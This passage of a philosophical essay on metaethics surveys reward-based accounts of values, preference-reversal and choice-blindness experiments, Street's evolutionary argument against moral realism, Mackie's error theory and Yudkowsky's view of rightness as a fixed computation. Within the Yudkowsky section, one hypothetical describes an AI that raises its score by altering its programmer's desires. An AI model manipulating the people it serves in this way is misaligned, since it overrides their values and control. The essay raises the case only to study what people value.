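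Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a fault in a television screen. If half of the picture turns blue, viewers conclude that the set has broken, because sets often break that way and the squirgles shown on it have never turned into blue rectangles. Similarly, people know that drugs interfere with reward, so they attribute the rush to that interference and don't take it as evidence about what they value.

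Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces motivation, objected in the discussion of the essay that people do not all classify drugs this way. Some say that a drug hacks their reward system, while others say that they love it. He thinks the difference depends on how a person feels about *herself pursuing* the drug. If she likes that thought, she says she wants the drug and plans how to get more, but if she dislikes it, perhaps because her friends would disapprove, she calls the craving an intrusion. She may believe that she has detected a corrupted signal, but her dislike of being a drug user came first and led her to call the signal corrupted. His other example is a man whose allergy pill makes him more and more tired. At some point the man stops blaming the pill, says that he just wants to sleep, and drops his plans for the day.

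The reply was that this mostly fits the original account. A person's model of the world includes a model of herself, so the drug and the thought of pursuing it can produce different rewards. She will then assign them different values.

This reply shows that their model can represent Byrnes's two drug users, but it does not show which of a person's signals are corrupt. A viewer knows how televisions break from having seen many of them, and can open the set to check, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a properly working reward system. If a contented user's rewards have favoured the drug for twenty years, the valuation that compresses them best will probably include the drug. The diner has the same problem, because her pleasure in the taste and her disgust both come from inherited machinery. She has to decide which to explain away, and Byrnes would expect her to discount whichever she dislikes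 having.

Upbringing makes this harder. Another commenter imagined a child who learns to find dutiful work rewarding because their playmates have a puritan work ethic. With different parents, the same child might have learned to find solving puzzles rewarding. Neither history seems to involve a fault like a broken screen, but the child didn't choose either one.

If someone lost all her reward signals and received a device for programming new ones, she would presumably try to restore her old reactions, which suggests that her values were never just a pattern in the signals. She has been compared to an engineer who loses a database and rebuilds it from temporary copies, even though the database is the authority in normal operation. The comparison fairly explains where the copies came from. But until she restored the signals, she would be acting on values that no current reward supports, and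 it seems natural to say that they are still hers.

### Do people have stable values to discover?

Nobody has recorded all the rewards a person receives in a lifetime, so we can't test directly whether human rewards compress into a consistent valuation. Psychologists have instead tested whether people's choices, the prices they put on things and their opinions are consistent with one another, as they should be if they all came from a single valuation.

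In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In a typical pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Someone who values the safe bet more should choose it and also ask more for it.

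Of 173 students, 127 (73%) set a higher selling price on the risky bet in every pair from which they had chosen the safe one. Students rarely made the opposite reversal, and 83% never did. They rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they were consistent, so they were not indifferent between the bets. When other participants named buying prices instead of selling prices, these reversals were less common but still occurred.

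The bets in those experiments were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a third with 14 students, who played for real money on a roulette wheel and could revise each answer twice. Six of them always reversed when they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did. Carelessness does not explain this. Under the best fit of a pure-error model, reversals in both directions would have been equally common, but 32% of the responses were reversals in the expected direction and 5% in the other.

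Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with one student whose answers show how such a pattern could lose him points. He chose the safe bet all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the risky bet and 400 for the safe one. If he acted on these answers, he would buy the risky bet for 550, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for 400. He would then have neither bet and 150 points fewer, and the experimenter could repeat the cycle. The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about a scheme like this, and two insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

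Lindman found similar reversals at about the same time, and David Grether and Charles Plott brought them to economists' attention in 1979. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds count for more.

These results show that a person's values can't be read directly from her prices or choices, but Wentworth and Lorell never proposed that they could. A student could value money consistently and still do poor arithmetic with it. The reversals would threaten the compression criterion only if the rewards themselves shifted with the form of the question, and Lichtenstein and Slovic did not measure whether they did.

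Moral opinions are closer to what most people mean by values. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The experimenters then asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a hidden strip of paper had come away from the page and reversed two of the statements, so someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email now appeared to have agreed that they should.

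69% of the participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three judges who did not know the original ratings read the participants' statements and agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The accepted reversals shifted answers by an average of 4.4 points. People with extreme views noticed reversals more often, but they still missed 31.4% of those made to answers at the very ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing than others.

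Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. In the first experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at a photograph of the one they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to report 87% of the swaps at the time. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, have since used the method to shift religious beliefs and attitudes.

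Other recent work suggests that people notice more than they admit. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found that people's pupils widened during the swaps whether or not they reported them, and concluded that people hesitate to speak up. Some of the 69% may therefore have noticed and kept quiet. Politeness explains less convincingly why half the participants argued clearly for the other side, although someone too polite to object might also feel obliged to defend the answer in front of her.

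Philosophers disagree about what the remaining cases show. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) considers whether the woman in the park still opposes monitoring and is wrong about her own view, or whether her view has changed and she hasn't noticed. There is some evidence that choices can change preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people have shown a greater liking for the swapped-in option within seconds. In a larger group of studies, people rate some items, choose between two of them, and then rate the chosen one higher. Critics pointed out that the choice might only reveal a preference that the first rating had measured badly. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled the experiments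 that avoid this problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that people have no real attitudes, since that would mean half of Sweden had no view on the country's most visible moral disputes. But under the compression criterion, a person can have real values on some subjects and hardly any on others. A woman's rewards might fit a very stable valuation of her children's safety but hardly any valuation of email monitoring. Her opinions about monitoring also depend on her beliefs about terrorism and the police, so they can change while the values behind them stay the same. On this reading, the surveys partly support Wentworth and Lorell, because they show how poorly people know what they value. They also suggest that people may have hardly any values to discover on some questions.

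### Mistakes about one's own values

Where a stable pattern exists, a person can be factually wrong about it. The student had planned ten years of her life around the false belief that she valued surgery. The diner could mistake a reflex for a considered dislike. Someone else could say he had discovered his true values when his upbringing or a drug had in fact changed them. These mistakes matter because someone who is wrong about what she values is likely to choose badly by her own standard.

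In each case the mistake is in a belief about a value, not in the value. The man who hurts animals might make this mistake too, and find that he had only ever enjoyed his friends' laughter and that hurting animals when he was alone gave him nothing. But if the suffering itself has rewarded him every time, and he feels no disgust even on reflection, then his belief that he values it is true and well supported. His neighbours could not teach him anything new about his values.

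## Realist accounts, the evolutionary argument and error theory

Moral realists think a man who hurts animals may know exactly what he values and still be wrong to value it. On their account, self-knowledge would not correct his mistake, because he is wrong about cruelty, not about himself.

The strongest form of realism holds that minds detect values rather than make them. On this view, everyone can fail to detect values correctly, so a ranking of values can be right even if everyone rejects it.

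Ordinary moral practice seems to fit this view. As Kantymir observes, people who disagree about morality offer reasons and try to change each other's minds, which they rarely do over matters of taste. Opponents of slavery endured great hardship to convince others that it was wrong. They seem to have meant more than that slavery was worse by their own standard, since they thought it had been wrong before anyone objected.

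Realists disagree about what kind of fact they are detecting. Naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, or consist in them, much as water is H2O. If the wrongness of the man's act is the same thing as its causing pointless suffering, it can explain why his neighbours object. Sturgeon answered Harman in roughly this way. But it is difficult to say which natural facts are the moral ones. G. E. Moore pointed out that someone can agree that an act causes pointless suffering and still ask, without confusion about words, whether it is wrong. Naturalists reply that people could once ask whether water was H2O, even though it was.

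Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are not natural facts and cause nothing. Derek Parfit, the best-known recent defender of this view, compared them to mathematical truths, which people discover, rather than to fictional characters, which novelists invent. The view explains why no description of nerve fibres or customs settles what is right. But if moral facts cause nothing, they cannot act on a brain, so it is hard to see how anyone finds out about them.

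Street's definition of realism excludes many naturalists. She classes a view as non-realist if it makes which natural facts count as good depend on people's attitudes, and she puts Peter Railton's account of a person's good in this group. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, notes that nearly all naturalists base value on desires or on experiences such as pleasure and pain. Even a utilitarian who thinks that people ought to satisfy everyone's preferences would seem to be a non-realist. Berker suggests that the test should be whether the utilitarian's principle itself depends on attitudes. If the principle holds whether or not anyone cares about satisfying other people's preferences, the utilitarian is a realist.

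### Would anything matter without moral facts?

Parfit held that the link between smoking and early death gives everyone a reason not to smoke, even someone who has no wish to live long. He argued that if there are no such objective truths about reasons, nihilism follows and nothing matters. Peter Singer's collection *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016) let philosophers Parfit had criticised respond. One of them, Schroeder, reports in *What matters about metaethics?* that Parfit thought he and predecessors such as Henry Sidgwick would have wasted much of their lives if normative truths turned out to be reducible to other facts.

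In *Nothing "Really" Matters, but That's Not What Matters*, her reply in that collection, Street accuses Parfit of conflating two claims. She accepts the first, that there are truths about what matters and people have some idea of what they are, but denies the second, that these truths are independent of everyone's attitudes. Parfit's conclusion that nothing matters follows from her denial only if mattering requires this independence, which is what they disagree about. Railton and Allan Gibbard, an expressivist, likewise insisted that some things would still matter if their own theories were true.

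Parfit's defenders can agree that things would still matter *to* people, and say he meant that nothing would matter objectively. But that makes the charge much less alarming. A woman who cares about her friends cares about the friends themselves, and it isn't obvious why she should care less on learning that no fact independent of all valuers requires her to care.

The charge has more force in the case of the cruel man. His neighbours want to say that the animals' suffering matters whether or not it matters to him. Street can agree that it matters to the neighbours, and that the man has a reason to stop if his other values support one. If they don't, she cannot say that he has overlooked a reason. Parfit could, and this is the practical difference between them. If realism were false, people would lose this way of criticising the man, but that is not evidence that realism is true.

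### The Darwinian dilemma

Street's case against realism starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. People almost everywhere think they have reason to survive, help their families, do more for their own children than for strangers, and return favours. They could in principle have believed the reverse, and selection explains why they don't. Chimpanzees seem to share some of these tendencies, since they also protect their young and help those who have groomed them.

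Street thinks that selection acted on dispositions simpler than moral opinions, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks. Language and reflection came much later, and people can reject a disposition when they reflect on it. But if the dispositions had been very different, people's moral opinions would have been different too. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon mate with them. If humans had evolved in the same way, their considered views about infanticide would presumably be different. Street admits that such evolutionary explanations are speculative, but says that her argument depends only on their outline.

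Realists then face the question of how these evolutionary influences relate to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, people who trust their values are like sailors bound for Bermuda who let the wind and tides steer. They might arrive, but only by luck. Given how many sets of values are conceivable, most human moral beliefs would then probably be false.

Realists can reply that people have had thousands of years to correct their values by reasoning. Street agrees that reasoning has changed human values a great deal. But nobody can examine a value without relying on other values. Someone may give up a prejudice against foreigners because she thinks suffering counts equally wherever it occurs, but that conviction has a history too. If all the starting points are unreliable, checking them against one another will make them more consistent without bringing them closer to the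 truth.

Realists can say instead that there is a relation between evolution's influence on our values and moral truths, because ancestors who grasped those truths had more surviving offspring. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis with a simpler rival, the "adaptive link" account. On that account, a judgement such as "I should help those who help me" spread because it made people return favours, which helped them survive and reproduce. The judgement would have had this effect whether or not it was true.

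She thinks the adaptive link account is better in three ways. First, it does not need to assume any independent moral truths. Second, it makes clearer how moral judgements helped creatures survive and reproduce. A creature that fails to notice a fire may burn, but failing to notice a non-natural moral fact has no such physical effect. Detecting many other truths, such as those about very low-frequency radio waves, would also be useless to most animals or waste their energy. Third, the account explains more of what people believe. The tendency to treat outsiders worse than one's own group makes evolutionary sense, but few realists would say that people have it because outsiders really matter less.

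In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account by arguing that the three main objections to it fail. Most realists have looked for a different answer to the evolutionary argument.

Street argues that her challenge applies to naturalists as well as non-naturalists. Humans could well have evolved to notice natural facts such as suffering, but naturalists must also know that badness consists in suffering, and they rely on their moral convictions to work that out. Street therefore asks how evolution could have made those convictions reliable. She gives a similar answer to the suggestion that moral insight is a by-product of general intelligence, like the ability to do astrophysics. She argues that such a specialised capacity would be very unlikely to arise by accident, and that if it grew out of a simpler capacity for moral insight, realists must explain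 where that simpler capacity came from.

Pain is probably the hardest case for Street, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Her reply depends on what realists mean by pain. They may mean a sensation that someone could enjoy. For this case, she imagines a patient with a broken leg who comes to like the feeling because of a new drug. It is implausible that the feeling itself still gives him a reason to stop it. If realists instead mean a sensation that the sufferer dislikes by definition, its badness depends on that dislike, which is an evaluative attitude.

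Realists can accept that and deny that it matters. They usually claim that pain is bad whatever people *believe* about it, not that it would still be bad if nobody minded the sensation. This view is more modest than the realism Street defines, but it still allows that a whole society could be wrong about pain. In any case, she discusses only whether people have reason to avoid their own pain. To criticise the cruel man, his neighbours need to show that an animal's pain gives *him* a reason.

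### Third-factor replies

Street assumes that if evolution produced moral beliefs that tend to be true, it must have done so because true moral beliefs helped people to reproduce. Berker shows that this does not follow. Suppose you tell a friend that you plan to stay at home sick tomorrow, and you do stay at home. Your plan explains both your friend's true belief and your staying at home, although neither caused the other.

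David Enoch (2010) called explanations of this kind third-factor accounts, and Berker traces the idea to Robert Nozick in 1981. One example is the belief that parents ought to look after their children. Looking after children keeps them alive and out of pain, so parents who were inclined to do it left more descendants, and the inclination spread. According to the realist, the fact that it keeps children alive and out of pain also makes it right. The same natural fact then causes people to hold the belief and makes the belief true, so it is no accident that the belief matches the moral truth. The moral truth does not have to cause anything. Enoch's own version starts from the assumption that survival is at least somewhat good.

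Street has two objections. Realists have to know that keeping children alive and out of pain is what makes caring for them right, and evolution influenced that conviction too, so she can repeat the dilemma. She also thinks the explanation begs the question, because its defenders assume that some familiar moral beliefs are true, observe that evolution favoured them, and conclude that evolution led people towards the truth.

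Street contrasts this with an evolutionary explanation of eyesight. Ancestors who could not see predators and cliffs tended to die, which helps explain why our eyes are reliable. Saying "I see a table, and evolution gave me my eyes, so my eyes are reliable" explains nothing. Both arguments rely on things people learned by using their senses, but she thinks the first gives some reason to trust those senses.

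Berker is unconvinced by the contrast. He imagines a book of unknown origin about a lost period of history. Halfway through, it describes how officials checked all such books and destroyed the inaccurate ones. A reader who doubted the book should not trust it more after reading this passage. In his view, an account of evolution likewise gives someone who doubts the senses no more reason to trust them, because we know the account only through our senses.

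Berker's main argument is that Street's objections apply equally to her own view, on which a person's reasons depend on that person's values. The view easily explains why people are often right about their own reasons, since their judgements help to make those reasons what they are. But suppose a neighbour judges that the cruel man has a reason to stop. On Street's view, whether she is right depends on the cruel man's attitudes, which are as independent of her mind as a realist's facts would be, so her judgement doesn't help to make itself true. She can find out what he cares about and apply Street's theory to work out his reasons, but a realist can likewise find out what hurts the animal and apply a principle about suffering. Both need a principle that links ordinary facts to reasons, and Street has to explain how she knows hers, just as the realist does.

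Street answers that an alien with completely different values could arrive at her theory by the same arguments, so it does not rest on any particular values. Berker disputes this. The theory implies that a perfectly consistent Caligula would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. An alien who was more certain that this was false than of anything in Street's argument could reasonably reject the theory.

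Berker therefore advises realists to treat moral beliefs case by case. They can say that evolution misled people about some matters, perhaps including whether incest is wrong in itself, but led them towards the truth about others, such as the badness of their own pain, through a third factor. Other beliefs may come from a general ability to reason. He also doubts that the adaptive link account is complete, because it doesn't explain why humans evolved moral judgements at all when bare motives to act would have needed fewer resources.

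These replies rebut the claim that evolution in particular refutes realism. Street herself says that any good causal explanation of human values would raise the same problem. Berker adds that Street's argument, even if it worked, would establish only that either realism is false or people have little moral knowledge. Street dismisses the second possibility without arguing against it.

A third-factor account does not solve the older problem of how anyone can justify the convictions from which moral reasoning starts, so it gives no help to anyone who doubts them. Creatures that had evolved like lions could construct such an account too. They would assume that it is good when a male spreads his own line, note that killing a rival's cubs achieves this, and conclude that evolution had led them to the truth. Berker rightly says that perception faces a similar problem. But people who disagree about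 whether there is a table in a dark room can check by walking across the room, and the man and his neighbours have no comparable test.

Realism could therefore be true and still do little to help the neighbours. It would give "our values are better" the meaning they want, but they would still have to decide whose values *are* better by reasoning from convictions they already hold, as non-realists do.

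### Mackie's error theory

J. L. Mackie agreed with realists about what moral claims mean but disagreed about what the world contains. In *Ethics* (1977), he argued that a person who calls an act wrong is claiming that it has an objective feature that requires everyone not to do it, whatever they want. He thought nothing has such a feature. If he was correct on both points, all ordinary claims that something is right or wrong are untrue.

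Mackie gave two main reasons for denying that there are objective values. The first was the extent of moral disagreement between societies. People who disagree about monogamy mostly approve of whatever way of life they grew up in. This is easier to explain if their way of life shaped their approval than if some of them perceive moral facts and others do not. Realists answer that people have also disagreed about the shape of the Earth, and that many moral disputes come from different circumstances or factual beliefs. Mackie's second reason was that objective values would be very strange, or "queer". Merely knowing about one would have to give a person a reason to act, and nothing else in the world works like that. People would also need a special faculty to detect such values.

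This second reason depends on the assumption that moral facts would have to be very different from everything else, which naturalists deny. Non-naturalists reply that some requirements of reason, such as the requirement to believe what the evidence supports, are just as strange, and that Mackie relies on them when he asks readers to accept his argument. An error theorist can give up these objective requirements too, but then she cannot say that people objectively *ought* to accept her theory.

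Mackie's view implies that no value is better than another in the sense speakers intend. It does not imply that cruelty and kindness are equally good, because that is also a claim about objective value and is untrue for the same reason as "kindness is better". Nor does it imply that cruelty is permissible, if permissibility is supposed to be an objective moral status.

### What to do with an untrue practice

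Error theorists disagree about whether people should go on making moral claims. Richard Joyce proposed in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) that people could treat morality as a useful fiction. Someone who tells herself that she must not break a promise may resist temptation better than someone who weighs the consequences each time. If a philosopher questioned her, she would say that she did not believe the claim, but she could immerse herself in it in daily life, as she does in a novel. However, the fiction may stop working when she is most tempted, because that is when she has most reason to remember that it is a fiction.

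Abolitionists would drop moral talk altogether. Ian Hinckfuss argued in *The Moral Society* (1987) that moral talk makes conflicts harder to settle and helps powerful people justify their position. Joshua Greene's dissertation, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth About Morality* (2002), makes a related case for revising moral talk. Greene argued that realism is false and that evolved emotions make it seem true. When both sides in a dispute feel they can simply see what is right, each concludes that the other is blind or wicked. He thought people would understand each other better if they thought and talked about morality in ways that did not imply moral facts.

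A couple who argue about eating meat could, for instance, each say how much they care about animals, health and tradition, and look for a diet both can accept. The proposal works less well for the cruel man, who can agree that his neighbours care about animals and reply that he does not. Whether moral talk causes more harm than it prevents is an empirical question. Moral talk has inflamed many conflicts, but the campaigners against slavery also used it.

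Kahane, in *If Nothing Matters*, doubts that people could take such a discovery calmly. If nothing at all is good or bad, it cannot be true that they *should* carry on as before. He thinks they probably wouldn't, because someone who stops believing that anything is worth caring about will tend to care less. This would not matter if nothing does, but if things do matter and people wrongly come to believe they don't, the harm could be very great. Kahane suggests that this is a practical reason not to look into the question. His argument concerns nihilism about all value, so an error theorist who denies only objective *moral* facts, and who still loves her children, need not fear the same result.

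### What people mean by "wrong"

Mackie's argument requires that ordinary moral claims presuppose objectivity. If most people who call an act wrong mean only that it violates their own standards or their society's, many of their claims are true and there is no general error. Psychologists have tried to find out what people mean.

In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked participants whether statements about science, ethics, social convention and taste were true, false or a matter of opinion. They then told each participant that someone else disagreed, and asked whether the other person must be mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was. Participants treated ethical statements as almost as objective as scientific ones, and much more objective than statements about convention or taste.

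The answers behind this average differed widely by topic. Participants mostly treated the wrongness of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as an objective matter, but they tended to call abortion and assisted dying matters of opinion. This is strange if "wrong" always means the same thing, because people argue more fiercely about the ethics of abortion than about the ethics of robbery.

Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011) that the answers also depend on who disagrees. In one case, a man tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. When two people from the participants' own culture disagreed about whether this was wrong, participants tended to say that one of the two had to be mistaken. They were less likely to say this when one of the two came from an isolated tribe, and less likely still when one was an extraterrestrial whose species cared only about increasing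 the number of pentagons in the universe. On Mackie's premise, where the two come from should make no difference.

Both experiments rely on questions about disagreement, which people can easily misread. A firm realist might say that neither side need be mistaken about abortion because she isn't sure who is right, or because she assumes that the two people have different circumstances in mind. Calling something "a matter of opinion" may likewise mean only that it is controversial.

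Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright designed the study in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020) to reduce these problems. They explained the distinctions to participants, checked that they understood, and offered a wider choice of answers, including ones corresponding to relativism, expressivism and error theory. Most answers were anti-realist, although many participants gave different kinds of answer to different questions. The explanations may have changed what participants thought, since people who have just learned about five theories of morality are no longer typical speakers.

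In *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020), Lance Bush and David Moss asked people to explain their answers to questions like these and found that many had not understood the questions as the researchers intended. Some people may have no settled view about whether morality is objective, in which case their answers are little evidence of what they mean by "wrong".

These findings do not refute Mackie, who was describing what moral language presupposes, not what speakers would say about it if asked. Someone can use the word "now" correctly while having mistaken ideas about time. But the evidence makes it hard to maintain that *all* moral claims presuppose objective values. If only some do, an error theory would apply only to those. A neighbour who says cruelty is wrong, and means that it violates standards she shares with the people around her, may be saying something true.

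Professional philosophers favour realism more than Pölzler and Wright's participants did. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. On a more detailed question, about 32% favoured naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism, 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "realism" meant. Some of the naturalists may hold that value depends on what people desire, and Street would count them as on her side.

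## Rightness as a fixed computation

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that "wrong" refers to something that human minds compute, but that changing the minds would not change what is wrong. He developed this view in a series of blog posts in 2008, and *The Meaning of Right* is its main statement. If "wrong" meant only "violates the standards of the people around me", cruelty to animals would stop being wrong once a whole town came to enjoy it. Most people would deny that this made the cruelty acceptable, and Yudkowsky tried to account for that denial without moral realism.

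### From labels to properties

Yudkowsky starts from the way people plan. In his example, a train is heading for a child tied to the tracks. Flipping a switch would stop the train, pulling a string would flip the switch, and pressing a button would pull the string. If it is right to save the child, and nothing else is at stake, it is right to press the button. Rightness passes backwards from an outcome to whatever leads to it. When Yudkowsky was sceptical about morality, he could imagine that human life had no value, but he never thought to doubt this backward flow.

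A simple machine could plan in the same way. It works forwards from its possible actions, labelling every situation it could reach, and backwards from situations in which the child lives, labelling whatever leads to them. When a situation has both labels, the machine has a plan and carries it out. Yudkowsky thinks "should" is how a much more complicated procedure of this kind feels to the person running it.

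There are facts about the label, even though it is not an extra ingredient of the world, as electric charge is. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that automatically sees the remainder when the number of objects in a group is divided by five. To this mind, 17 pebbles and 12 pebbles look alike, because both leave 2. The mind would be right that 17 leaves 2, which anyone who can count could check, but wrong to think that remainders are a substance attached to pebbles. Remainders are derived properties, which exist only in the sense that there is a definite way to compute them.

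Yudkowsky can agree with Mackie that no act has a built-in demand on everyone and still hold that there are facts about what is right, just as there are facts about remainders even though a remainder doesn't require anyone to do anything. He thinks that people who become nihilists on learning that physics doesn't label acts right or wrong are confusing the absence of a value with a value of zero.

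For the simple machine, "should" stands for "leads to the child living". For a person, it stands for a huge function that depends on who survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. Nobody could write this function out, because it is too large and people can't inspect it. It also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind if she heard them. Her present opinions therefore only approximate the function's outputs, and she can be wrong about what is right.

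### Two-place and one-place words

Some words seem to describe a thing but also depend on who is judging. Yudkowsky's example is "sexy", which we can treat as a two-place function that takes a judge and a person to be judged. If we fix the judge, we get a one-place function that takes only the person to be judged.

"Right" can be treated as a two-place or a one-place function. Let F(agent, situation) be the verdict on a situation that follows from the agent's own way of evaluating things. If we fix the agent to be the neighbour as she is today, we get a one-place function, f(situation) = F(neighbour today, situation). Yudkowsky claims that when she says "right", she means f.

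Suppose someone slips her a pill that makes her want to kill people:

| | Before the pill | After the pill |
|---|---|---|
| F(neighbour at the time, killing) | Wrong | Right |
| f(killing) | Wrong | Wrong |

F's output changes because it depends on her current state. Because f doesn't depend on that state, she can say today that killing would still be wrong even if she came to want it and to think it right. She might kill someone after taking the pill, but Yudkowsky would say that something other than morality was then controlling her actions.

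*Morality as Fixed Computation*, also from 2008, compares two calculators. One computes 2 + 3, and the other computes what it will display when someone presses those keys, so any answer it displays is correct. If "right" meant "whatever I decide", people would be like the second calculator and could never decide wrongly.

He reached this comparison by thinking about how to design an AI. Suppose an AI scores the future by how much people have of what they want and how strongly they want it. Its programmer weakly wants something scarce, and 20 units of it would score 20. The AI can get a score of 60 by altering the programmer to want iron atoms strongly and giving him 30 units of those. Hardly anyone would welcome this, which suggests that people do not judge a future only by whether its inhabitants have what they want at that point.

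A commenter replied that people do sometimes change their desires to make them easier to satisfy. Ascetics try to, and many people would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. But someone who takes that pill probably wants to be healthy, and is changing her tastes to serve a value she keeps. The programmer, by contrast, would lose the values he might have used to judge the change.

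### Rigid designation

Philosophers call a term a rigid designator if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. "The tallest woman in the village" is not rigid, because it would have referred to someone else if the woman who is actually tallest had stopped growing at twelve. If the villagers nickname her "Spire" because of her height, they can say that Spire might have been short and still be talking about her. Her height explains how the name came to refer to her, but it isn't what the name means.

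Richard Chappell, a philosopher who debated these posts with Yudkowsky, takes "right" in this theory to rigidly designate a particular set of values, such as happiness and survival. The speaker's own values, suitably idealised, determine which set, much as the woman's height determined who got the nickname. On this reading, murder would still be wrong if Chappell had a killer's desires, but he would then speak a slightly different language, in which the sentence "Murder is right" was true.

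Yudkowsky acknowledges the comparison in *By Which It May Be Judged* but says he doesn't see his view that way. He compares "fair" with "number". People need something like axioms to establish what they are talking about when they talk about numbers, and the idea of equal division does the same for "fair". This is a different account of how the word gets its subject, but it still keeps that subject fixed when a speaker imagines having other desires, as the pill case requires.

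### Ranking other people's values and one's own

A speaker's fixed standard, f, most naturally ranks values by the situations that result when people act on them. The neighbour's function counts animals' pain, so it ranks the man's values below hers, and would still do so if the whole town adopted his. It can also rank the values of ancestors who enslaved defeated enemies, and any values she might come to hold herself.

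She therefore can't improve her values by changing the standard. But after taking the pill she would use "right" for a different function. By that function her new values would be better than her old ones, so she and her future self could each condemn the other.

The theory is more useful for judging how someone's values changed. A relativist can call a change progress only from a present point of view, but Yudkowsky can sometimes claim more, because a person's function includes the arguments that would persuade him. Suppose the cruel man learns more about how animals suffer, thinks about it, and stops hurting them. If he was open to such considerations all along, the change was an improvement by his old function too. But if a drug removed his taste for cruelty and no argument could have done so, the change was an improvement by his neighbours' function and damage by his old one.

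The philosopher Toby Ord questioned this part of the theory in the discussion of *Morality as Fixed Computation*. He had suggested a summary on which "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected it, because it makes "should" a word for what the speaker would do. Ord then imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's function includes her openness to those arguments, so her "should" plausibly refers to the total pleasure of everyone. This is close to Ord's summary in practice. The difference is that total pleasure would make an act right for Mary, whereas the fact that she would come to favour it would not. (David Lewis's dispositional theory and Yudkowsky's own "coherent extrapolated volition" make more direct use of what people would want on reflection.)

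Ord also asked whether two good changes can add up to a bad one. Suppose a person approves of a first change by her original values, and of a second by the values she then has, but would not approve of the end result by her original values. Yudkowsky called this progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of modern civilisation. He can reconcile this with a fixed standard if the Greeks' horror would not be the final output of their own function, because they had not heard all the arguments that would have changed their minds.

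That answer depends heavily on what counts as an argument. Yudkowsky says that learning a fact counts and taking a drug does not, but he admits that this is itself a moral judgement, and that hearing the same arguments in a different order might leave someone with different values. If so, there is no single f to hold fixed until someone decides how to combine the different orders, which would be another moral judgement. The choice-blindness experiment in the park gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, since many participants argued against opinions they had just given.

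### Why this function?

Infinitely many functions map situations to verdicts, and critics asked why anyone should follow f in particular. Yudkowsky replied that the question already uses the word "should". If the critic uses "should" to mean f, the answer is whatever f outputs; otherwise, the critic is asking about something else.

He answers Moore's open question in a similar way. "Why is it right to save this child?" is like "Why does 2 + 2 = 4?", because there is something to work out. "Why is happiness good?" is more like "Why does 4 = 4?", because happiness is already one of the things that "good" stands for. The question seems open because nobody can see their own function written out and recognise it as what they mean by "good".

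Massimo Pigliucci, in *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013), objected that Yudkowsky had assumed that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. Logic can't establish this, because reasoning has to start from premises, and Pigliucci thinks the premises of morality come from the biology of social animals. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution explains why people use this function, but denies that evolution makes saving a child right. If it did, a different biology could have made killing children right, which is the kind of conclusion the pill case was meant to avoid.

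Pigliucci is correct that logic does not pick out the function f, but no one has an independent standard that does. Someone who uses f finds it special because it favours things such as children living and being happy, while to an outsider f differs from other functions only in that she uses it.

The function is still more than a reflex, because it allows some of a person's values to correct others. Yudkowsky discusses someone who is disgusted by interracial marriage and calls this his moral intuition. There is no general rule that people must obey their intuitions, and the argument that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent can outweigh the disgust. But the cruel man's function could allow such corrections too, and he might revise many of his values and remain cruel.

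### Pebble-sorters and Moral Twin Earth

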